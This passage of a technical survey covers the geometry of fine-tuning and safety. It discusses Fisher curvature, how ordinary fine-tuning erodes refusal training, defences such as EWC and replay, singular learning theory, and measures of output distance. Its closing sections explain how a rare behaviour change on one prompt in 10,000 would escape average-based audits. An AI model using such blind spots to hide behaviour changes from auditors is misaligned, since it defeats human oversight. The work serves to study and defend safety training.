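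The score also depends on how far the weights moved. If every weight change doubles, the score quadruples. The random projection mixes directions that were originally separate, so even a weight change with no true overlap gets an average score, under the usual scaling, of about ‖ΔW‖² times the sum of F's eigenvalues, divided by 4,096. A dataset could score higher just because it moved the weights further. Dividing by ‖ΔW‖² would remove this effect, and comparing the result with ‖ΔW‖² alone would show whether the direction adds information beyond the size of the change.

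Gradient length alone can be a useful guide for choosing fine-tuning examples. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected 3,000 of about 15,000 harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset by the length of each example's gradient, without using a Fisher matrix, and fine-tuned models on them.

| Examples used | Harmful compliance, Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful compliance, Llama-3.1-8B |
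|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, unlike the long replies a chat model normally writes. Clipping the large gradients was less effective than leaving those examples out, so step size can't be the whole explanation. But the overlap score has to outperform gradient size, a much simpler measure, before anyone can claim that it works because of its geometry.

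### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions that affect only safety. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and used the leading singular vectors of the difference as the candidate safety subspace. They did the same with models they had trained only on safe replies. The experiments covered five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

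If the subspace were specific to safety, it should matter more for harmful training than for useful training. To test this, aligned models were fine-tuned on mathematics, on harmful replies, or on a mixture with 20% harmful examples, and only the part of each update inside the subspace was kept. The table shows the result for Qwen-2.5 1.5B trained on the mixture, with harmfulness rated from 1 to 5.

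| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Top half of the candidate directions | 55% | 1.80 |
| The same number of random directions | 52% | 1.68 |
| All | about 60% | 2.16 |

The candidate directions carried more of the harm than random ones did, but also more of the improvement in mathematics. Removing them from the update lowered mathematics accuracy faster than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions in which the model is sensitive in general. They also compared the main directions of different updates and found that, in aligned models, harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training, not with the reversal of alignment. The activations for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than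 with those for mathematics prompts.

These findings don't directly contradict those of Springer and colleagues. The Fisher subspace contains the directions in which a small change would most affect replies to safety prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues' subspace contains the directions in which alignment moved the weights furthest, and a large movement can have a small effect on the outputs. The t⁴ argument also doesn't require that the sensitive directions affect only safety.

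Ponkshe and colleagues found that mathematics training and harmful training share more directions than expected by chance, which may conflict with the curvature explanation's assumption that fine-tuning starts out orthogonal to the Fisher subspace for safety. If mathematics training also overlaps with that subspace, ordinary fine-tuning enters it from the first step, the loss grows as t², and curvature coupling isn't needed to explain the damage. One could test this by computing the Fisher matrices for safety prompts and mathematics prompts in the same model and comparing their leading eigenvectors. If they overlap, any method that protects these directions will also interfere with learning mathematics.

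### Fisher measurements layer by layer

Guo and colleagues computed an empirical Fisher matrix for each block of weights before and after the refusals collapsed. They did this separately for 100 refusals from the safety training data and 100 science questions with correct answers. Before the extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue averaged 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions. The sensitivity of refusals is therefore more concentrated, which supports the low-rank condition, though each estimate again uses only 100 gradients.

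Safety training made the largest eigenvalues for refusals about 100 times smaller in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then shrank them further in the middle layers, but made them 11.2 times larger in the last layer's MLP output matrix. In a model trained on science questions instead of refusals, the same fine-tuning made the corresponding eigenvalue for science questions only 1.2 times larger. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact and disrupts the late step that turns that recognition into a refusal.

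The choice of Fisher matrix makes the size of these changes hard to interpret. An empirical Fisher matrix shrinks as the model fits the labels better. In the simplest case, where a single logit determines the probability p of a labelled refusal, the matrix's only entry is (1 − p)². If safety training reduces the error 1 − p from 10% to 1%, the entry falls 100-fold, and if fine-tuning then raises the error to 3.3%, the entry grows 11-fold. Changes in how well the model fits its training data could therefore produce changes this large. A change in fit would not easily explain why the eigenvalues rose in the last layer but fell in the middle ones, so the location of the changes is better evidence than their size.

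In a causal test, Guo and colleagues copied the last layer's activation at the start of the reply from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But only a normalisation and the final conversion to logits follow the last layer, so copying its activation almost amounts to copying the answer. Their behavioural results are better evidence that the knowledge survives. Making the fine-tuned model begin its reply with an apology cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9%, and training on just 10 safety examples brought it back to 0%.

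They also tried ASAM, an optimiser designed to find flat regions of the fine-tuning loss, on models whose safety training used about 10,000 examples. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, harmful compliance for Llama was 42% with ASAM and 60% without it, and for Qwen it was 25% and 68%, so flatness seems to help. LoRA, which limits how the weights can move, helped more, with rates of 11% for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen, though these rose to 31% and 17% after 5,000 examples. In the Qwen models of Springer and colleagues, LoRA was hardly safer than full fine-tuning.

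### Penalising movement in sensitive directions

If refusals depend on directions with high Fisher curvature, a natural defence is to make movement in those directions expensive. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 to stop networks forgetting old tasks, does this by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Here θ_safe is the aligned model's parameters, Fᵢ is the diagonal Fisher entry for parameter i on the safety data, and λ sets the penalty's strength. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the penalty comes from treating the old task as evidence about the weights and approximating the resulting distribution by a Gaussian. With the full Fisher matrix, the penalty would be λ times the approximate KL divergence on the safety data, so EWC is a diagonal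 approximation to a KL penalty on safety prompts.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared EWC with other methods on a safety-trained Llama 2-7B. Each cell gives the rate of harmful compliance, followed by the score on the new task.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0%, 24.8% | 6.2%, 95.4% | 46.4%, 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8%, 23.8% | 1.6%, 92.2% | 8.7%, 8.5% |
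| A-GEM | 0.9%, 22.6% | 1.6%, 95.4% | 0.4%, 20.7% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5%, 22.0% | 0.7%, 94.4% | 0.5%, 18.9% |

EWC helped preserve safety on every task, but it left much of the damage from mathematics training and reduced the model's coding score by more than half. The diagonal approximation, the strength of the penalty and the overlap between safety and coding could each be responsible, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

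The two better methods keep 250 to 500 safety examples and use them throughout fine-tuning. Dark Experience Replay penalises any difference between the model's current and original logits on these examples. It compares the outputs directly, so it doesn't depend on a quadratic approximation that gets worse as the weights move. But when 10% of the fine-tuning data were harmful, models trained this way refused 9 to 16% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

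A-GEM checks whether the next step would raise the loss on the stored examples and, if so, removes the part of the gradient that would raise it. It uses no second derivatives. Springer and colleagues argue that such first-order defences fail because the fine-tuning path curves, but they make an exception for methods that keep updating the projection. The results for A-GEM suggest that frequent updating is enough when the fine-tuning data are harmless. When 10% of the data were harmful, however, compliance with harmful requests rose to between 7 and 17%.

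Two newer methods are also described in terms of Fisher information, but neither tests whether a Fisher matrix computed from safety data identifies what to protect. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) penalises the part of a LoRA update that lies along leading Fisher eigenvectors, and adds two other penalties. Das, Borah and colleagues report that this reduced the loss of safety by up to 50% on their own benchmark, using one Llama 3 model. But they compute the Fisher matrix from the new task's loss, not from safety data. They did find that movement along its leading eigenvectors reduced refusals, which fits the conclusion of Ponkshe and colleagues that the most sensitive directions matter for many behaviours at once.

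*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala et al., 2026) studies guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. Fine-tuning a guard called WildGuard on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%, and the paper's method reduced it to 3.6%. In Granite Guardian, fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate from 85% to 0% and the method restored it to 75%, but this test used only 20 prompts. The method penalises changes in the activations for a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, weighting some directions more than others. The paper calls these weights Fisher information, but they are the mean squared activations along each direction, which don't measure how much the output would change if the activations changed. The method is therefore closer to replaying safety examples than to elastic weight consolidation (EWC).

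## How is complexity measured when many parameter settings compute the same function?

Damping makes the Fisher matrix invertible, but it hides how freely the weights can change without affecting the outputs. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed from about 2001, uses that freedom to measure a model's complexity. The measure comes from Bayesian model comparison.

### The Laplace approximation and the BIC

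Bayesian model comparison scores a model by the probability it gives to the data, averaged over all its parameter settings. For n independent examples, the score is

Z = ∫ exp[−nL(w)] φ(w) dw

Here L(w) is the average loss on the examples, and the prior φ(w) is a probability density describing how plausible each setting w was before anyone saw the data. A model with many parameters may fit the data closely at its best setting, but the weighted average Z is low if few other settings fit nearly as well. Researchers usually work with the free energy, −log Z, where lower is better.

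For large n, only settings near the best one, ŵ, contribute much. The Laplace approximation replaces the loss there with a quadratic whose curvature is the Fisher matrix F. The integral is then Gaussian, and for d parameters it gives

Z ≈ exp[−nL(ŵ)] φ(ŵ) (2π/n)^(d/2) det(F)^(−1/2)

−log Z ≈ nL(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det F − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(ŵ)

The determinant of F is the product of its eigenvalues. A large determinant means that the loss rises steeply around ŵ, so few settings fit well and the free energy is higher. But only the first two terms grow with n. Keeping those two gives the 1978 Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of ½ log n for each parameter.

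The approximation works well for a coin that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. With a uniform prior on the probability of heads, the exact free energy is 3.229 nats above the loss term nL(ŵ). The full Laplace formula gives 3.228, and the BIC penalty is 3.45.

### Where the approximation fails

If F has a zero eigenvalue, its determinant is zero and the Laplace formula makes Z infinite. The BIC stays finite because it omits the determinant, but it penalises parameters that the data do not constrain as much as those they do. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular, including practically all neural networks.

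A small example is y = w₁w₂x plus noise, where the noise has variance 1, x² averages 1 and the true product w₁w₂ is zero. The Fisher matrix has rows (w₂², w₁w₂) and (w₁w₂, w₁²). Its determinant is zero everywhere, and at the origin every entry is zero, so all steps from there have zero Fisher length. Yet a step to (0.5, 0.5) changes the outputs. The KL divergence from the true distribution is ½w₁²w₂², which is fourth order near the origin, so its quadratic approximation there is zero.

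The divergence is zero along both axes, and many settings therefore fit almost perfectly. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the share of settings with divergence at most ε is s(1 + log(1/s)), where s = √(2ε). The table compares this with a regular model that also has two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise, with uncorrelated inputs and true weights of zero.

| Allowed divergence | Share of settings, regular model | Share of settings, y = w₁w₂x |
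|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.16% | 18% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0016% | 2.9% |

For a broad class of models, this share shrinks in proportion to

ε^λ [log(1/ε)]^(m−1)

as ε approaches zero. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the two-weight regular model has λ = 1. The product model has λ = ½ and m = 2.

When the divergence behaves like w₁^a w₂^b, the coefficient is the smaller of 1/a and 1/b, and the multiplicity is 2 if they are equal and 1 otherwise. For example, w₁²w₂² gives ½ with multiplicity 2, while w₁²w₂⁴ gives ¼ with multiplicity 1. More complicated functions first need a change of coordinates called a resolution of singularities, which always exists but is hard to compute. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give the first algorithm guaranteed to find the coefficient for any polynomial in two variables.

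### Watanabe's theorem

Watanabe proved that, for large n,

−log Z = nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term

where w₀ is a setting that reproduces the true distribution. The coefficient λ therefore takes the place of d/2 in the BIC. For the product model with n = 1,000, the penalty is 3.45 − 1.93, or about 1.5, against 6.9 under the BIC. These figures omit constants. Averaging exp(−½nw₁²w₂²) over the square of possible weights includes them and gives 1.8, so the BIC still overstates the penalty by about 5 nats.

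The product model's penalty is lower than the 3.45 for the simpler model y = wx, because multiplying two weights makes products near the true value, zero, more likely under the prior. If the true product were 0.5, the coefficient would still be ½, but the multiplicity would be 1 and the penalty would be 3.45. Complexity in this sense therefore depends on the data as well as the model.

The coefficient also predicts how well the model does on new data. Averaging the predictions of all settings, weighted by how well each fits the data, gives an expected KL divergence from the truth of about λ/n. For n = 1,000, this is 0.0005 nats for the product model and 0.001 for the regular one. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the conditions for this result, which include independent examples, a model that can represent the truth exactly and a loss that is an analytic function of the weights.

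A singular Fisher matrix doesn't always require this theory. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) proves that λ is half the rank of the Fisher matrix if the rank stays constant near the solution. In the product model, the rank is 1 on the axes except at the origin, where it drops to 0. Half the rank there would be 0, but the true coefficient is ½. The theory adds most at points like this, where the Fisher matrix has a lower rank than it does nearby.

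### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Training produces one particular solution, w*. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a local version of λ from the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within a small tolerance of the loss at w*. When the multiplicity is 1, halving the tolerance divides this volume by 2^λ.

The local coefficient provably stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so the main objection to measures of flatness does not apply to it. In the earlier model with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the local coefficient is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the second minimum is 50 times sharper.

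To estimate the coefficient, they sample weights near w* from the distribution

exp[−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²]

scaled to have total probability 1. Here β is 1/log n, and γ controls how closely the samples stay to w*. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

If the loss is exactly quadratic and γ is negligible, each direction with positive curvature adds ½, so the total for a regular model is d/2. The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches and adds random noise to each step.

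The choice of γ affects the estimate. With a quadratic loss, a direction of curvature μ contributes ½μ/(μ + γ/(nβ)), so γ/(nβ) works like damping. If n = 1,000 and μ = 0.1, the direction contributes 0.47 when γ = 1 and 0.06 when γ = 100. The γ term also uses Euclidean distance, so the estimate can depend on the coordinates even though the true coefficient doesn't. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), enlarging the neighbourhood used in the definition can lower the coefficient but never raise it.

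Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and whose coefficients are known, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. But sampling can fail without warning. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five samplers on similar networks. Ordinary SGLD was sensitive to the step size, and many of its runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. In a small language model, it could also return plausible but wrong estimates. A version that adapts the step size for each weight worked best. No existing theorem guarantees that any of these samplers converges on such networks.

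Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, reports estimates well below d/2 for polynomial regression, a regular model. He suggests that limiting the inputs to a short interval makes the model singular. This can't be the reason, because two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical. A more likely reason is that high powers of small inputs barely affect the loss, and the γ term makes the estimate miss directions with such low curvature. He also used polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 with only 500 examples.

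*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure that uses the KL divergence from the trained model instead of the loss. This measure needs far fewer samples and also works for networks that have not reached a minimum.

### Does the coefficient track what a network learns?

Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimated coefficient and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The true coefficients are unknown for such networks, so only comparisons between similar models are meaningful. The link between lower coefficients and higher accuracy is also a correlation, and the training settings could affect each separately.

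Grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time and then improves abruptly, is a stricter test. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained small networks with squared activations to add numbers modulo 53. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums improved, although they estimated it from the training data alone. The trace of the Hessian followed the coefficient closely until the networks had generalised, then rose while the coefficient kept falling to a plateau.

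Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the coefficient. As predicted, its final value rose linearly with the modulus and the number of hidden units. But the formulas don't explain the fall. For their main network, with 1,024 hidden units, they give about 2,800 to 27,000 for a solution that memorises and about 81,000 for one that generalises, although the generalising solution was expected to have the lower value. The two values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as fixed. The generalising value would also be lower if the network effectively used fewer hidden units.

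Lakkapragada tested whether the drop in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. He trained 500 networks on the same kind of task, and 168 grokked. The trend was in the predicted direction but explained little of the variation. In a second setting, the direction of the trend depended on how he detected the transitions, and he called the result inconclusive. The hypothesis comes from chemistry, where reaction rates depend on the energy barrier between two states, and he had no estimate of such a barrier.

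### Susceptibilities and retraining

The coefficient is a single number, so it can't show which part of a network changed. Susceptibilities give more detail. For a component C, such as an attention head, let φ_C be the rise in loss when only the weights of C vary. The susceptibility of C to token y in context x is

−Cov[φ_C, loss on (x, y) − average loss]

where the covariance is over weights sampled near the trained solution. It estimates how giving the example more weight in the data would change the amount of freedom in C's weights. Influence functions, by contrast, concern the effect on an output.

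*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used susceptibilities to separate groups of attention heads with different functions in a language model with 3 million parameters, including a group of induction heads, which continue repeated phrases. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a model with 14 million parameters and found 510 interpretable clusters. Half of them matched features that another interpretability method had found in a larger model.

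In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested whether susceptibilities can predict the effect of changing the training data. They first reweighted the tokens most closely tied to the induction heads. Giving these tokens zero weight almost entirely prevented the heads from forming, while giving them four times the usual weight made the heads form sooner and more strongly. But most of these tokens were parts of repeated phrases, so simply reweighting repeated text might have worked as well.

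In their other experiment, small transformers had to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order, such as "())(". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by merely counting. Testing it on the omitted strings showed which rule it had learned.

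Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to choose extra examples that should raise the coefficient of one rule and so make networks favour the other. They trained 100 networks on each dataset. Higher accuracy on the omitted strings means more networks checked the nesting.

| Extra training examples | Intended effect | Measured effect on the coefficients | Accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
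| None | | | 31.0% |
| Almost nested | raise it for nesting | rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.4% |
| Almost equal counts | raise it for counting | fell for both, more for nesting | 49.7% |

Both datasets changed behaviour in the intended direction, although the second changed the coefficients in a different way than Wang and Murfet had predicted. This is the strongest evidence that the theory can help control how a network generalises, because both rules give the same answer on every added example. But the added examples also change the gradients throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show that the coefficient itself caused the shift.

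### A test at a billion parameters

Ji and colleagues compared geometry with causal effects in Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, at 154 points in its training. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They first used interventions, without geometry, to identify 26 attention heads and MLP layers that do most of the computation for this task. Removing the directions that store which brackets are open lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

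They then measured the geometry of all 144 components and compared it with the effect of removing each component's output.

| Geometric measure | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated coefficient at the end of training | effect of removing the component | 0.64 |
| The same, for brackets in natural text | effect of removing the component | 0.16 |
| Change in Fisher trace between checkpoints | change in the component's own effect | 0.51 |
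| Change in Fisher trace between checkpoints | change in the median effect of all components | 0.50 |
| Change in Fisher trace between checkpoints | change in a random other component's effect | 0.26 |

The Fisher trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model, so it was a poor guide to when a particular component took on its role. Measuring how strongly the model's outputs respond to scaling a component's output tracked the effect of removing that component much better (0.97 for changes). This is unsurprising, because shrinking a component's output slightly is a small step towards removing it.

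The experiment also casts doubt on what the usual estimates measure. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When Ji and colleagues kept only the samples where the predictions stayed nearly the same, the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and in one typical setting the fourth-order correction was only 0.032% of the estimate. The estimate was then a count of Fisher directions with enough curvature, and it kept growing as the sampling distribution became more concentrated. In this region, singular learning theory added almost nothing to what the Fisher matrix already showed. The interventions confirmed the roles of the components, but nobody tested whether changing the geometry would change the model's behaviour.

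### The argument for safety and its limits

Timaeus, a research organisation that works on singular learning theory, argues that the training data shape the loss landscape, which helps determine the algorithms a model learns and hence how it generalises. Two models can pass the same tests using different rules and then behave differently in new situations. If developers could use geometry to distinguish the rules, they might detect a dangerous one before it caused harm, or choose data that favour a safe one. The parentheses experiment shows each step in a very small model.

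One objection is that the theory is Bayesian and training is not. Suppose solution A has a coefficient 10 lower than solution B, but its loss is 0.001 nats higher. Their free energies differ by 0.001n − 10 log n, so Bayesian inference favours A up to about 117,000 examples and B beyond that. Gradient descent follows a path from one starting point without making this comparison, and Cullen and colleagues stress that grokking happens while the amount of data stays fixed. Dragutinović and colleagues also found that SGD and Muon can learn different rules from the same data, whereas the Bayesian calculation doesn't involve an optimiser. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that SGD finding the solutions Bayesian inference favours is a hypothesis, not a theorem.

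The other objection is that equally complex solutions can behave differently. Suppose two input features always agree in the training data and the network treats them symmetrically. A solution that uses only one feature then has the same coefficient as a solution that uses only the other, but their answers differ whenever the features disagree. A lower coefficient doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Levine points out that the theory doesn't ensure that the favoured solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut that works only on the training data. In the parentheses task, most networks trained on the original data learned to count. Lakkapragada also found that a wide network that memorised a wave-shaped function had a lower coefficient than a simpler model that generalised.

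## Can trained models be compared by the distance between their outputs?

Two networks with the same learning coefficient can produce different outputs, so some researchers compare the outputs directly. Output probabilities don't depend on the coordinates used for the weights or activations, so this comparison avoids the main objection to measures such as sharpness.

### Shared prompts and tables of distances

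The direct method is to give two models the same inputs, measure how far apart their predictions are on each one, and average the results. Both models must assign probabilities to the same outcomes, as image classifiers with the same labels do. Language models with different vocabularies don't meet this requirement, because a token in one vocabulary may not exist in the other.

The table method avoids this problem. For each model, it fills a table with the Fisher–Rao distances between that model's predictions on different prompts. It then checks whether the two tables rank the pairs of prompts by distance in the same order. The models don't need a shared vocabulary, because the method never measures a distance from one model's output to the other's.

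The drawback is that opposite behaviour can produce identical tables. Suppose model A refuses harmful requests with probability 0.9 and harmless ones with probability 0.1, while model B does the reverse. In both models, the predictions for a harmful and a harmless request are 1.85 apart, so the tables match. The direct method gives a KL divergence of 1.76 nats on every prompt. Matching tables therefore show that two models distinguish between the same prompts, but not that they respond to them alike.

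### Image classifiers that learn along similar paths

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) used the direct method to follow networks through training in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained 2,296 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and varied settings such as architecture, size, optimiser, data augmentation and random seed. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave them 151,407 models to compare.

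For each image, the overlap between two models' probabilities is Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), the cosine of half the Fisher–Rao distance between them. Averaging −log of the overlap over the images gives the Bhattacharyya distance between the models. The logarithm is needed because the overlap for a whole dataset is the product of the overlaps for its images. If every overlap is 0.99, the product over 50,000 images is about 10⁻²¹⁸, so almost any two models would seem to have nothing in common. The averaged logarithm gives a distance of about 0.01.

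Finally, they converted the distances between models into coordinates, using a variant of principal component analysis in which some coordinates reduce the squared distance instead of adding to it. Predictions on the training images have 450,000 free dimensions, but three coordinates captured 76% of the structure of the distances and 50 captured 98%. On the test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. Architecture had the largest effect on a network's path, followed by the optimiser. A large ResNet followed nearly the same path as a small one, but got further along it with the same number of updates.

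Part of the similarity comes from shared endpoints. Untrained networks give every class about the same probability, and successful ones end up close to the correct labels. Mao and colleagues built new coordinates from only four points: the uniform prediction, the correct labels, and two averages of models from early and late in training. After they left out the outlying models, these coordinates reproduced the distances about as well as the first eight original coordinates. The researchers suggest that the networks learn the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last.

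In the follow-up *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) found that linear classifiers trace out a similar low-dimensional set, although they can't fit the data perfectly. For linear regression, the number of dimensions depends on how unevenly the inputs vary, how large the correct weights are compared with the initial ones, and how long training lasts. Deep networks can fit random labels, so the low dimension doesn't come from a limit on what they can represent. The low dimension disappears when networks start with predictions very far from the usual initial ones. The finding therefore describes the task and the usual starting point more than what any particular network has learned.

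### A scale for language models

Language models with different vocabularies can each assign a probability to the same whole text. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) therefore describes each model by its log-probabilities for a fixed set of texts. The KL divergence between two models is then about half the variance, across the texts, of the difference between their log-probabilities. This estimate applies the variance rule for small changes to whole texts, so it is less reliable for models that are far apart.

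In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public training dataset.

| Models compared | KL divergence (bits per byte of text) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Different random seeds, 410 million parameters | about 0.1 |
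| Different sizes of Pythia | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 (median) |
| Random pairs of the same type | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 (median) |

Late in training, the squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but the KL divergence between outputs grew only as about the 0.2 power of that number. Ten times as many steps multiplied the KL divergence by only about 1.6, so the outputs had largely settled even though the weights kept changing.

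The scale measures the size of a change but not its kind. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, changed the outputs slightly more than fine-tuning, which is meant to change them.

The variance formula can also miss a change completely. Suppose a new version of a model produces one text half the time and halves the probability of every other text. If that text isn't in the test set, all the measured log-probabilities fall by log 2, so the variance and the estimated divergence are both zero. The true divergence from the old model to the new one is 1 bit, which is only 0.001 bits per byte for texts of average length. The divergence in the opposite direction can be far larger, because it weights each text by how often the new model produces it.

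### Ten language models with similar tables

Picozzi used the table method on ten language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They included transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks, and used four tokenizers between them. On 200 sentence openings from Wikipedia, the mean rank correlation between the models' tables was 0.88. It was 0.62 for tables of cosine distances between mid-layer activations.

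Several controls support the output result. Statistically removing the effect of the prompts' spelling, or of a simple predictor based on short word sequences, left at least 98% of the agreement. Shuffling the prompts reduced it to almost zero. For eight of the models, Picozzi converted each prediction to probabilities for the next byte of text, so that all eight had the same set of possible outcomes. Agreement was then 0.91, compared with 0.90 for the original predictions.

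The agreement is high even without the Fisher metric. In one comparison, it was 0.95 with Fisher–Rao distances and 0.89 with Euclidean distances between probabilities. The gap between outputs and activations depends on how similarity is measured. On prompts built from topic templates, rank correlations were 0.935 for outputs and 0.755 for activations, while centred kernel alignment, another standard similarity measure, gave 0.975 and 0.935. Activation distances also depend on the choice of coordinates, so low agreement between them doesn't prove that two networks compute different things.

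To test what determines the tables, Picozzi trained three network architectures, each in two sizes, on each of 16 artificial languages. Every language had 64 contexts and 64 possible next tokens. The languages came in pairs that matched in how common each token was and how predictable tokens were overall, but differed in which tokens tended to follow each context. Switching to the other language in a pair changed a network's table by almost exactly the difference between the two languages' true tables, while switching architecture hardly changed it. This is good evidence that the language determines the table, but he required every network to predict its language accurately, and networks that predict the same language accurately must have similar tables.

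### How much agreement follows from good prediction?

Let ρ(x) be the Euclidean distance between the square roots of two models' probabilities on prompt x. Its square is never larger than the KL divergence. If the tables use this distance too, which leaves the order of their entries unchanged, then by the triangle inequality the two entries for prompts x and y differ by at most

ρ(x) + ρ(y)

Two models that predict perfectly have ρ = 0 everywhere, so their tables are identical. More generally, Picozzi proves that the mean squared difference between the tables of models A and B is at most 4(ε_A + ε_B). Here ε is a model's excess loss, its average KL divergence from the true probabilities. If both excess losses are 0.001 nats, the root-mean-square difference between entries is at most 0.09, on a scale that runs to 1.41.

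Real models disagree much more than this. The next table shows pairs with the same tokenizer, which allows both kinds of comparison.

| Models | Median ρ on the same prompt | Rank correlation between tables |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.4B and RWKV 1.5B | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 1.4B and Mamba 1.4B | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 6.9B | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Pythia 70M and Pythia 6.9B | 0.71 | 0.78 |

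Disagreements this large could in principle change the order of the entries, so the worst-case bound does not guarantee that order for these models. The order still holds because how two models disagree on one prompt is largely unrelated to their predictions on other prompts. For the well-trained pairs, the actual errors were only 2 to 3% of the worst case.

Good prediction still seems to explain much of the agreement. Within the Pythia family, larger models had predictions and tables closer to those of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Picozzi also compared pairs of models while controlling for a third model's table. A third model with 70 million parameters accounted for 7% of the agreement, and one with 2.8 billion accounted for 54%. We would expect this if the models' tables are all imperfect versions of the one set by the true probabilities. But the exact figure of 0.88 also depends on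 how the models' errors are arranged, which the theorem doesn't predict.

The differences between models would matter most in an audit. Picozzi averaged the models' tables and removed that average from each one. A classifier trained on one model's remainder identified a prompt's topic 41% of the time in the same model but only 9% of the time in other models, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The remainder therefore contains information specific to each model, but high agreement between tables doesn't show whether that information matters for safety.

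### What an average can rule out

Suppose an update changes a model's answer on one prompt in 10,000 and leaves the rest unchanged. On that prompt, the new model always gives a reply to which the old model gave a probability of 0.67%, so KL(new‖old) is −log 0.0067, or 5 nats. The average over all prompts is only 0.0005 nats, but a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would give the changed answer 10,000 times a day.

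Ordinary training would easily hide this change. The smallest difference on Kishino and colleagues' scale, 0.01 bits per byte, is about 7 nats for a text of average length, more than 10,000 times the average here. The table method is no more sensitive. In a table for 10,000 prompts, one prompt affects 0.02% of the entries, so the rank correlation can fall by only about 0.001.

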